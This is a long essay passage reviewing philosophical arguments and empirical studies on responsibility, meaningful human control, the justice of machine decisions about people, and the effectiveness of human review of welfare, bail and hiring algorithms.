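Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates any such gap. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* presents Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If the harm can be traced to humans, they are responsible and there is no gap. If it can't, and machines can't sensibly be blamed, then there is no fitting target of blame and it is a mistake to demand one. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard also describes responsibility as a flexible process that can extend to new technologies, and is willing to consider holding some machines responsible in some ways.

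The first half of the dilemma is convincing within its limits, though tracing the harm may be hard. The second half is less convincing because it rests on equating the demand for someone to answer with a search for someone to blame. The claimant may instead want to know why her payments stopped and what the agency will do to prevent it from happening again. Those demands make sense even if nobody is to blame, and if no one has the job of meeting them, there is still a gap in accountability.

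In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) raise a different objection to the argument. They cite evidence from cognitive science that people often don't know quite what they are doing or why, and have less control over it than they think. Since people hold each other responsible anyway, imperfect knowledge and control can't be what makes AI special. This casts doubt on the first premise, because a standard strict enough to excuse the makers of a learning machine might excuse nearly everyone.

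Danaher accepts that there are gaps in responsibility and thinks some of them are welcome. Some choices are tragic, such as giving the last hospital bed to one of two patients, and a machine could spare a doctor the burden of having chosen. But this would be worse for the family of the patient left without a bed, because they might want to hear from whoever made the choice.

Other writers accept the problem and assign the responsibility to someone. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* assigns it to the people who help design or use a medical system, partly because refusing to use good systems would also lead to deaths. Karpova would spread responsibility across developers, deployers, users and regulators according to what each can foresee and change. This approach fits the way such systems work better than a search for a single culprit does. But Trufanova cites Floridi's warning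 that responsibility shared among many people easily becomes nobody's. She also mentions a bank that refuses a loan because of its model's output, leaving the applicant with no one to blame.

The applicant seems best placed to start with the deployer, which here is the bank. The bank decided to use the model, profits from it, can switch it off, and has the records and money to correct a mistake. If the developer sold it a faulty model, the bank can pursue the developer, which the applicant is in no position to do. In the Uber case, the Dutch regulator likewise fined the company without having to ask whether its software was an agent. Holding the deployer responsible does not mean that everyone who works for it is to blame, and organisations have an obvious motive to confuse their own responsibility with individual blame.

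### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Yet managers had known about the clogged filters that started the trouble, and the control room's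 designers had not given the operators the information they needed.

Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, and Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. The official French report listed several causes, but American news outlets focused on the pilots. Elish notes that US aviation rules have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although software now does much of the flying.

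Elish acknowledges that the operators in both cases made serious mistakes, but she objects that public accounts of the accidents covered only those mistakes. She chose a few famous accidents and studied how people explained them, so her work can't show how often blame is misplaced. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses and people blamed the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the story became public. Operators seem more likely to be blamed when an accident makes news immediately and they look as if they could have stopped it.

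In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. The car's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the emergency braking that came with the car. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver, who had been looking down, might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and was sentenced to probation.

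Ordinary moral reactions may encourage this. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany in which people in all three countries were willing to hold humans responsible for harm done by AI systems under their supervision. Those who deny that there is a responsibility gap see this as common sense, while those who believe there is one may see a danger that people who want to blame somebody will blame whoever is closest.

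A caseworker who approves hundreds of flags a week could easily become a crumple zone. Her name is on every decision, and when the errors come to light, the agency can truthfully say that a human approved each one. The claimant gains little if the caseworker loses her job, because the same software will keep flagging similar claimants. The claimant may even blame herself. Elish warns that people who believe a failure was their own fault may not use their legal rights, and a letter with the words "undeclared income" encourages that belief.

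### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control was meant to prevent both harm that no one answers for and blame for people who had no real control. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons. Many governments took it up in debates about autonomous weapons, but nobody had defined it precisely.

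Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the idea of meaningful human control a philosophical basis. They argue that being "in the loop" isn't enough, because a person can press the button without the information or options she needs to change anything that matters. They borrow from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for ordinary actions. The theory requires a person to act from a process that responds to reasons, which someone acting out of a phobia may not do. The process also has to be her own, which it isn't if someone has brainwashed her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these requirements into two conditions for a whole system of people and machines.

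The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the relevant facts. Whether a system meets it depends on how the system would respond if those reasons or facts were different. For example, one program distinguished wolves from huskies almost perfectly in its test pictures, but it did so by detecting snow in the background. It was not tracking the animals, and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

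The tracing condition requires at least one human involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The condition fails if the programmers know the system's limits but think the users are responsible, while the users accept responsibility but overestimate the system.

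### A fraud flag, step by step

Suppose a welfare agency's software finds a €900 payment into a woman's account, labels it "undeclared income: high risk", and flags her claim to an officer. The money is a loan from her sister to replace a broken boiler, and the agency's rules don't count loans as income. The officer sees the label and clicks "approve", and the woman's benefit stops.

Applying the tracking condition requires identifying whose reasons matter and what those reasons are. Here, the reasons are those of the legislators who wrote the benefit rules and the agency that applies them. Both presumably want to stop payments to people who aren't entitled to them and keep paying people who are.

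The next step is to change the facts and see whether the software still flags the case. If the €900 had been wages, the software would have been right to flag it. But it also flagged a loan, so it is detecting deposits, just as the other program detected snow. It would have flagged nothing if the woman had earned the money in cash and kept it at home, so it doesn't track whether she earned money, which is what the rules are about.

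The officer might make up for this, so the test has to cover her too. Suppose the woman had sent a letter from her sister explaining the loan. If the officer can open the letter, has time to read it, and can keep the payment going, then she and the software together may track the right reasons even though the software alone does not. If the officer's screen shows only the label and a button, the letter cannot affect the decision, and the condition fails even with a human in the loop.

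The tracing condition requires a person who understands both what the software can't do and that they will have to answer for the result. The developer knows that the software can't tell a loan from a wage, but assumes that the agency checks every flag. The officer knows that her name will be on the letter to the claimant, but believes that the software has already ruled out loans. Her manager knows only how many flags the team clears each week. None of them understands both. Someone could use the log to trace the decision to the officer in seconds, but that would not meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition.

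To repair this, the agency could teach officers what the software misses, show them the payment itself, and give them the time and power to refuse a flag. It could also use the software only where its weakness does no harm. For self-driving cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes away from pedestrians. A benefits office could similarly restrict the software to payments marked as salary by an employer.

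The officer has duties too. On their account, people who work with such a system should check whether it lets them do what they ought to do, and designers must make that check possible. The officer bears some of the responsibility if she could have learned about the problem with loans and never asked, but if the agency gave her no way to find out, the responsibility lies with the people above her or with the designers.

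Even a system that passes every step can treat people badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that meaningful human control is necessary for a good system but not sufficient. They describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. The weapon does what she wants, and she is clearly to blame, so it is under her control. Similarly, an agency whose leaders want to cut spending regardless of who gets hurt could have full control of software that does so.

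Their definition also requires a system to track human reasons but doesn't specify whose. Their examples include the reasons of designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers. The claimant could be included, but only if someone decides that her reasons are relevant, which the theory doesn't require.

### Can anyone measure it?

The main objection to these conditions is that it is hard to tell when a system meets them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that which reasons are relevant, whose reasons count, and how responsive a system must be all depend on the setting. Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition and that there is no agreement on how to apply it. They also report that the United States has criticised the idea as subjective and vague.

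Tracking is the easier condition to test. An auditor could take a thousand old files, relabel some of the wages as loans, and count how often the flag changes. But somebody must still choose which facts to vary and how many errors to allow. More testing won't settle a disagreement about how many errors are acceptable. For example, an agency that wants to recover money may accept one false flag in ten, but a claimant who would lose her rent money probably won't.

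Tracing depends on what people know and understand. The condition is met if someone is merely "in the position to understand" the system, and an agency could claim this of any officer who has a manual. An exam would show whether she knows that the software confuses loans with wages, but not whether she remembers this late on a Friday with sixty flags left to review. Experiments are needed to find out how reviewers behave under such pressure.

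The objection is serious if a regulator wants a score or a pass mark, but weaker if the conditions are used to find failures. Courts decide whether people have taken "reasonable care" without a unit to measure it, and find some cases hard and others easy. In the boiler case, nobody needs to know how much control would have been enough, because the officer could not even see what the €900 was for.

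## Is it wrong to let a machine decide about a person?

Suppose the agency repairs its software so that it can tell a loan from a wage, and the software now makes fewer mistakes than the officers did. The woman with the broken boiler might still think it wrong for a machine to decide whether she can pay her rent. Philosophers and lawyers have given four main reasons for thinking so: the machine treats her as a thing, judges her by what other people did, gives her no reasons she can use, or subjects her to a power she can't check. We can test each objection by imagining the same agency with no software, only hurried officers who barely read the files. If the objection applies equally to them, replacing the machine with a person won't remove it.

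### Treating a person as a thing

Under Immanuel Kant's formula of humanity, people must always treat one another as ends and never merely as means. The word "merely" leaves room for using people in acceptable ways. A passenger uses her driver to get home, but she doesn't wrong him as long as he has agreed to the trip and she respects that he has aims of his own. Germany's constitutional court relied on a similar idea in 2006 when it overturned a law that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked plane. The court objected to treating people as objects and depriving them of their rights, as Huq (2020) recounts in *A Right to a Human Decision*.

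In 1995 the philosopher Martha Nussbaum listed seven ways of treating a person as a thing: using them as a tool, denying that they make their own choices, treating them as unable to act, as interchangeable with others, as something one may break, or as something one may own, and ignoring what they feel.

Benefits software fits parts of this list. It treats two claimants with the same database entries identically, and no field records what a month without rent money is like. But an examiner who marks papers without names also treats the candidates as interchangeable, and they usually welcome this. Nussbaum thought that much depends on context. A man may use his lover's stomach as a pillow without harm if she doesn't mind and he otherwise treats her as a person. An anonymous score may be harmless too if the rest of the process treats the claimant as a person. The philosopher Rae Langton later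 added silencing to the list, meaning treating someone as if they couldn't speak. This happens to a driver whose account is closed before anyone asks about her detour, and to a claimant whose letter an officer files without opening.

*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) discusses a version of Kant's rule that might apply especially to machines. It comes from the philosopher P.F. Strawson, who distinguished explaining what someone does by her reasons from explaining it by causes. A man who credits all of a woman's achievements to her upbringing treats her as a link in a causal chain, even if he means it kindly. A model that predicts missed payments from age and postcode seems to do something similar. It can't ask a person why she missed a payment, whereas the hurried officer could, even if he seldom does. This difference is shrinking, because current AI agents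 can ask her and use her answer.

Huq doubts that human decisions are more dignified in practice. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may rank a person within minutes, air her failings in front of others, and take a dislike to her. Huq thinks a machine might spare her this. He says that some of the millions of people who talked to Woebot, an automated therapist, found it easier because they didn't feel judged, and suggests that welfare claimants, whom others often look down on, might feel the same. This is a good reason to let people apply through a machine if they want to, but a weaker reason to let the machine refuse them, because a claimant who avoids an officer's contempt may still find that nobody has considered what she said.

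### Judging one person by what others did

A model trained on past cases may flag the woman's €900 deposit because most people with similar deposits turned out to be hiding wages. She can object that her case is different.

The simplest form of this complaint applies to human decisions too, because everyone judges by generalisations, including an officer who trusts a payslip because payslips are usually genuine. Huq points out that governments require seat belts and vaccinations based on statistics about whole populations. He also cites the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who holds that treating someone as an individual means using all relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. Software could in principle do that better than an officer with ten minutes per file.

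A better version of the complaint depends on whether the decision is about the future or the past. Huq explains it with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out of the room, infers that the screen is blue, while his friend walks past and sees that it is. Both have good grounds for their belief. But if the screen had been another colour, the friend would have noticed and the owner would still have believed it was blue, so only the friend's kind of evidence is sensitive to the truth.

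Suppose nine in ten people with deposits like the woman's were hiding wages. That statistic would be the same even if she were the one in ten who wasn't, so it resembles the owner's evidence. A bank record naming her sister as the sender resembles the friend's. Huq accepts the distinction but thinks it matters mainly for deterrence, since people have less reason to obey a rule if the penalty doesn't depend on what they did. He argues that deterrence is the state's concern, not the individual's, and that most public uses of machine learning are predictions anyway.

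That answer is incomplete, because a woman punished on evidence that would have looked the same had she been innocent has a complaint of her own, whatever the effect on deterrence. Fraud flags at a benefits agency or a ride-hailing company are also claims about what somebody has already done. Statistics can be a good reason to review someone's account, but not to stop their money before anyone has reviewed it.

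Grant and colleagues develop a related objection that also applies to predictions. They imagine a judge deciding whether to grant pretrial release to a defendant with a long criminal record. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, gives him a high score. But his neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his crimes and that surgeons have removed it. The program cannot take this evidence into account. Even if its scores are highly accurate on average, the judge would wrong the defendant by ignoring the neurologist. Grant and colleagues conclude that, besides keeping the error rate low, decision-makers owe it to people not to ignore readily available evidence in their favour.

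Decision-makers must ignore some evidence. An employer shouldn't count an applicant's race against her even if race predicts performance in his records. Removing the race column may not help, because a model can often infer race from other data. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's soccer". A model can therefore harm a person by using too much information about her, as well as too little.

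Both dangers are worse when the model is a "black box", meaning roughly that even experts can't tell which rules it applies. Another hiring tool learned to favour applicants called Jared, and a flaw like that is easy to miss if nobody can read the rules. But people are often wrong about why they made a decision, and many discriminate without noticing. Grant and colleagues accept that their argument therefore counts against human judgement too. They propose a third option, a simple model whose rules people can inspect, and cite research in which such models often beat human experts and perform about as well as black boxes. If they are right, the objection applies to both opaque software and unreflective officers, but much less to a simple, published formula with someone available to hear about the tumour.

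### The bail study

The best argument for letting machines decide is that people do it badly. The best-known evidence for this is a study of bail in New York City, published in 2018 by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Judges there decided whether defendants would wait for trial at home or in jail, and state law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court.

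The researchers collected 758,027 such decisions from 2008 to 2013. They trained a model on some of the cases to predict who would miss court, using the current charge, the criminal record and age, but not race. Then they tested it on cases left out of the training. Judges had released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released missed court.

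One difficulty is that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges may also see things that aren't in the data, such as a defendant's manner or a family in the front row. New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges faced similar defendants. The researchers therefore took the people a lenient judge had released and let the model choose which of them to jail as well, until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. The model's choices prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' choices did.

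In a simulation of the whole city, using the model to rank defendants would have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing any more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without any more missed court dates. The researchers could also reduce racial disparities in jailing while keeping much of the gain. The judges seem to be inconsistent as well as mistaken. A model trained to imitate them did better than they did, probably because it copied their habits without their day-to-day variation.

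These figures suggest that refusing to let machines decide does serious harm. A person in jail before trial may lose his job or home though no court has convicted him. Someone who insists on a human judge must be ready to tell him that he is in jail partly because a person made the decision. Deciding by an accurate, consistent rule may respect him more than leaving the decision to a judge who would have released him on another day.

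But the results came from a simulation, and later work has made the evidence less clear. Megan Stevenson found that after Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk score in 2011, releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges went back to their old habits. Huq mentions that in 2019 a group of researchers challenged whether such tools can predict an individual's violence at all. In 2021 David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull found that a sophisticated model for bail decisions would release white defendants more often than Black defendants who were equally likely to misbehave, although the model hadn't used race.

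Ashesh Rambachan's 2024 analysis of New York allowed that judges might have aims the model was not built for. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. This supports a more modest version of Kleinberg's main finding, that replacing the judges who make these mistakes would help. The evidence against the other judges is weaker.

Using the model also meant assuming that predicting who would miss court was the right task. It ranked people by that risk, and the only remedy on offer was jail. A 2020 study of New York summonses for minor offences found that text-message reminders cut missed court dates by about a fifth. Some people had forgotten their court date, and a text would have helped them more than a better prediction.

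### Reasons a person can use

Washington, D.C., adopted a model called IMPACT in 2009 to identify weak teachers and used its scores to help decide whom to dismiss. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues lost their jobs, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) builds a philosophical argument on cases like this one.

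Vredenburgh begins with what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's own interests to those in charge and to pursue them under their rules. This requires people to be able to influence the rules, plan around them, and get mistakes corrected afterwards. The teachers could do none of these. She thinks the interest in self-advocacy is especially important in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare agencies and, often, employers and lenders. She holds that such institutions are legitimate and fair only if the people subject to them can advocate for themselves in this way.

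A right also has to be necessary and not too burdensome. Vredenburgh argues that people need more than some evidence of wrongdoing, and gives the example of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no such help and would learn nothing from a score of "red". They need to know the rule used to judge them and why the employer thinks it is a good one.

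The cost objection is that a simple explanation may leave out what the person needs, while a detailed one made for her alone may cost the institution too much. Vredenburgh answers that institutions owe people the general rules and the reasons for them, with free experts to help, but needn't reconstruct every step of every decision. Her example is the Australian government's automated search for welfare overpayments. The software spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights, so it wrongly sent debt notices to people with seasonal work. A fruit picker wouldn't need to see the code to object to this, only a sentence explaining the averaging.

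The example works well because the fault was in the rule. When the fault is in one file, such as a stranger's income recorded under the claimant's name, she can't find it from the general rule and needs to see her own data. How to produce explanations that people can act on is partly a design question.

Vredenburgh says that her argument applies to opaque bureaucracies as well as algorithms. She opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which human officials arrest and execute Josef K. without telling him the charge. Others deny that there is a right to explanation in most cases. *No right to an explanation* rejects the most popular versions, including a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained. Huq observes that states often act without giving reasons. Courts decline to hear appeals without saying why, and legislatures pass laws that they never properly justify. He adds that the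 reasons for an algorithm's decisions exist, because its designers supplied them when they chose its data and target. That is true of the averaging in Australia, but the fruit picker could not use those reasons until somebody told her what they were.

Language models complicate the argument because they can write reasons for any result. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use generative AI in rulings on unemployment benefits. The system would read the hearing transcript and evidence, recommend an outcome, and supply an analysis. A human referee would sign or revise the decision, and the department would investigate whenever the referee and the system disagreed. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

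A claimant might receive a clearer letter than a tired referee would have written. But she will read it as an explanation of why the decision went against her, when somebody may have signed it after only a glance. If she points out a flaw in the reasoning, there may be nobody who was actually persuaded by that reasoning. An officer who copies a standard paragraph into every refusal wrongs her in the same way, but the Nevada system would make the wrong harder to notice because its paragraphs would be about her case.

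### Power that nobody can check

A person can receive a correct result, with reasons, and still be at someone's mercy. Republican political philosophers, of whom Philip Pettit is the best-known recent example, hold that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in her life at will. They call this domination. A slave is dominated even if his master is kind and never gives him an order, because the master could stop being kind tomorrow. A driver who has never lost her account may be dominated to a lesser degree if the company can change the threshold overnight without telling her.

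Seth Lazar applies a related idea to computer systems. According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, he argues that the public must be able to know how governing power works and challenge it when necessary, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. On this view, both the public and the person refused are owed an explanation. Ji, drawing on Lazar, adds that someone already exercises such power when choosing what a system will count as need or merit, before the system has judged anyone.

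Human officials can dominate people too, but machines change this kind of power in ways that a careless office can't easily match. Different officers make different mistakes, so a claimant whom one treats badly may do better with another. If one model decides every case, or many employers buy the same one, a person it misjudges may be refused everywhere. Officers can also balk at a cruel instruction, resign over it or tell a journalist, while software applies a new threshold immediately. Huq notes that human involvement also acts as friction, because a state that has to pay someone to make each decision will tend to make fewer of them.

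He nevertheless doubts that giving each individual a right to a human decision would do much about this. He writes that it would take "heroic assumptions" to expect scattered people under pressure from a state or company to use such a right to shift the balance of power. Decades of procedural rights for American defendants haven't shifted it. He would rather break up concentrations of power directly. Republicans could agree with much of that, since they want power to be controlled, and having a human official decide doesn't achieve this if nobody can overrule the official.

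### Huq's case against a general right

Huq questions whether anyone facing a consequential decision should have the right to have a human make it. Because people already choose a system's data and goals, he thinks the right must mean human judgement after the software has classified the person. He finds no general justification for it in accuracy, dignity, reason-giving, individual treatment or the balance of power.

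He also thinks the right could do harm. A human who checks a good model will correct some of its errors and add others, and may add more than they correct. His main example is the US federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow them, and differences between judges then grew sharply. By one estimate they doubled, and a defendant could get six months more just by being assigned to a harsh judge.

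Huq himself raises the hardest case for his view. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was found only because one conscientious person checked. Huq replies that sympathy for her shouldn't decide the matter, because a system should be judged by its overall mix of errors, including those a human reviewer would add.

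But the sentencing example doesn't quite fit Taylor's case, because federal judges gained discretion over how severe to be in every case, while Taylor needed somebody to correct a fact. An agency could let people challenge the facts, and require a reason for any change, without giving its officers broad discretion. Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers would use even that narrow power well.

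Huq also limits his conclusion. He thinks machines are unsuited to decisions that have too little data, no clear outcome to predict, or a moral component. Many consequential decisions have a moral component, such as whether a claimant had a good excuse for missing an appointment, which isn't just a prediction. For the remaining decisions, he tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", under which the system must avoid flawed data and meet the standards of its industry, though privacy, equality and due process need further work. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes him as favouring better decisions, whether from humans or machines, and suggests that the public's preference for humans may fade.

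Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, dispute the premise that human judgement is so bad that machines must improve on it. They argue that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations, which comparisons of human and machine decisions leave out. The bail study illustrates their point fairly well, since it measured missed court dates but not mercy. Huq would answer that nobody has a right to mercy, but a person might still reasonably want to be judged by someone able to show it.

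Shany (2023) asks how lawmakers and campaigners have justified new human rights in practice. He looks at moral claims, analysis of the problem and breadth of political support. By that standard, a right to a human decision could become established without the single philosophical foundation that Huq looked for. European law already contains a version of this right.

### What the people being judged say

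In 2018 Reuben Binns and colleagues ran three studies in Britain of how people judge automated decisions. They interviewed 19 people in a laboratory, then ran online experiments with 325 and 65 participants. Everyone read about decisions such as a refused loan or a missed promotion, with explanations in different styles. One participant objected that the system was "reducing a human being to a percentage", a phrase the researchers used as their title. Others complained, much as the philosophers do, that the decisions were arbitrary or generalised from other people. Some, as Huq notes, found the very idea of deciding something important from past data unfair.

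The style of explanation made a clear difference only to people who saw several styles and could compare them. For those who saw just one, the kind of decision mattered more. All the participants were reacting to invented cases, with no real loan at stake.

People also tend to call a decision fair when they like the result. In 2020 Ruotong Wang and colleagues asked online workers about an algorithm that would decide whether they received a valuable qualification. Workers rated it as fairer when it decided in their favour, and the result affected their ratings more than learning that the algorithm was heavily biased against some groups did. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment, which compared five styles of explanation. The explanations helped people understand the decision,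 but a favourable result did more to make it seem fair.

An experiment on whether people want a human to decide therefore has to vary the result as well. Gizem Yalcin and colleagues did this in 2022 in ten studies in which companies accepted or rejected people's applications. Accepted applicants felt better about the company if a human had made the decision, but it made little difference to how rejected applicants felt, though they had the most to complain about. The researchers suggest that people enjoy taking credit for a success, which is easier when a person has recognised their merits, and find ways to explain away a rejection whoever it comes from.

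Other experiments suggest that people care less about having a human decide than about some of the things a human usually provides. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) asked thousands of Americans about court cases heard by human or AI judges. People thought the human judges were fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision they could understand. In 2023 Mireia Yurrita and colleagues gave 267 people a loan scenario and separately varied whether it included an explanation, human oversight, or a way to contest the result. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest the result made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had any effect.

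These ratings can't show that a procedure is just, because the online workers forgave a biased algorithm when it favoured them, and an agency could raise its scores by writing warmer letters. But the loan experiment casts doubt on deployers' common assumption that telling applicants a human is watching the system will reassure them. The applicants seemed to care more about whether they could challenge the decision.

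## Does putting a human in the loop keep humans in control?

Lawmakers seem to trust human oversight more than the people in the loan experiment did. Many laws and official guidelines accept software in consequential decisions if there is a human in the loop, meaning that someone must approve each decision, or can change it, before it takes effect. This protects people only if the reviewer can tell the software's mistakes from its correct results. Researchers began testing whether reviewers can do this long before current AI systems existed, and most of their findings are discouraging.

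### What the policies ask for

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores that American courts and child protection services use. It sorts them by what the human is supposed to do.

Twenty of the laws restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green objects that a human already makes the final decision in most high-stakes government uses of software, so these rules don't cover those uses. Where the rules apply, a deployer can avoid them by having somebody sign off on the result. Many of the laws also let a person ask for human review afterwards, but she has to know about this right and may be harmed while she waits.

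Another 14 documents emphasise human discretion. For example, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and stresses that its supervisors have "full discretion". Green argues that people tend to use such discretion badly. They find it hard to judge how accurate a prediction is, so they often reject good advice and accept bad advice.

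The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. They suggest reviewers should be able to overrule the software, understand how it works, and weigh all the other evidence. According to Green, most reviewers in high-stakes settings can already overrule the software, and this hasn't helped. Explanations sometimes make people trust wrong advice more, and people still rely on software too much even after training and explicit instructions to check it.

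He also thinks that many of these policies contradict themselves. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence because he would have received the same one without the score. The court was worried about scores changing sentences, but a score is useless if it never changes them.

Green drew on published studies without pooling their results, so his conclusion that the "vast majority" of the evidence is against human oversight is a judgement. The studies all predate ChatGPT, so that judgement is about older systems, and later studies have tested parts of it.

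### How checking can add errors

A human reviewer can introduce errors as well as correct them. Suppose an agency's software decides 10,000 cases and gets 1,000 wrong. A reviewer checks every case and corrects half of the errors, but she also wrongly reverses 5 per cent of the 9,000 correct decisions. She has fixed 500 decisions and spoiled 450, so her 10,000 reviews have reduced the number of errors only from 1,000 to 950.

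Now suppose the agency improves the software until it gets 95 per cent of cases right, and the reviewer works exactly as before. She corrects 250 wrong decisions but overturns 475 right ones. That leaves 725 errors, compared with the 500 the software would have made alone.

The general rule is simple. If *e* is the share of cases the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of correct results she wrongly reverses, review reduces the number of errors only if

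*c* × *e* > *r* × (1 − *e*)

This reviewer helps only if the software is wrong in more than about 9.1 per cent of cases. If the software improves, she can start to do harm unless she also becomes more reluctant to overrule it.

The calculation counts all errors as equally bad, which few claimants would. If all 10,000 decisions were to stop somebody's benefit, the reviewer's 500 repairs would restore money to people entitled to it, and her 450 mistakes would continue payments to people who weren't. An agency could reasonably accept that even if her mistakes outnumbered her repairs. But if the decisions were to keep paying, her mistakes would take money from people entitled to it. According to Green, evidence from several American jurisdictions shows that judges often overrule software in this harsher direction, detaining defendants it recommended for release.

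### Following the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong, and it reduces the share of errors that a reviewer catches. Psychologists who studied it in aviation distinguished errors of commission from errors of omission. An officer who approves the flag on the boiler loan, even though the sister's letter is in the file, makes an error of commission. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a claimant who is getting too little money because the software raised no alert.

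People who fail to check a system's output aren't always lazy. When a system is nearly always right, it is rational to turn to other work, as Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. After a long period without trouble, people may stop checking altogether, which psychologists call "learned carelessness". Police officers in London who tested live facial recognition had much less excuse for trusting the system. Green cites research showing that they judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

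The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the Act as apparently the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that awareness is enough, partly because the bias also depends on how the deployer organises the work, while this duty falls on the provider. It would also be hard to prove in court that a reviewer was biased, because many decisions have no agreed right answer.

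A trial with a language model also suggests that knowing about AI offers limited protection against its errors. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues had 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, diagnose written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. Those who saw only correct suggestions scored 84.9 per cent on average, while those who saw deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73.3 per cent. The trial was small, and the researchers planted far more errors than a good model would make, but the doctors were experts in the task and free to ignore the suggestions.

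Reviewers may also accept a machine's advice more readily when it confirms a stereotype, which is called selective adherence. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this in the Netherlands with a hypothetical decision about renewing teachers' contracts. In their first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed an algorithm no more than they followed a human expert who gave the same advice. But in the second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a negative prediction about a teacher when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the human expert.

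The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, reviewers can learn to resist biased advice, though it's unclear how long the effect lasts.

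In the hiring study *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), 528 people screened CVs, sometimes with recommendations that imitated the racial preferences of real AI systems. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, they chose candidates of each race equally often. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90 per cent of the time. The AI sometimes influenced people even when they thought its recommendations were poor.

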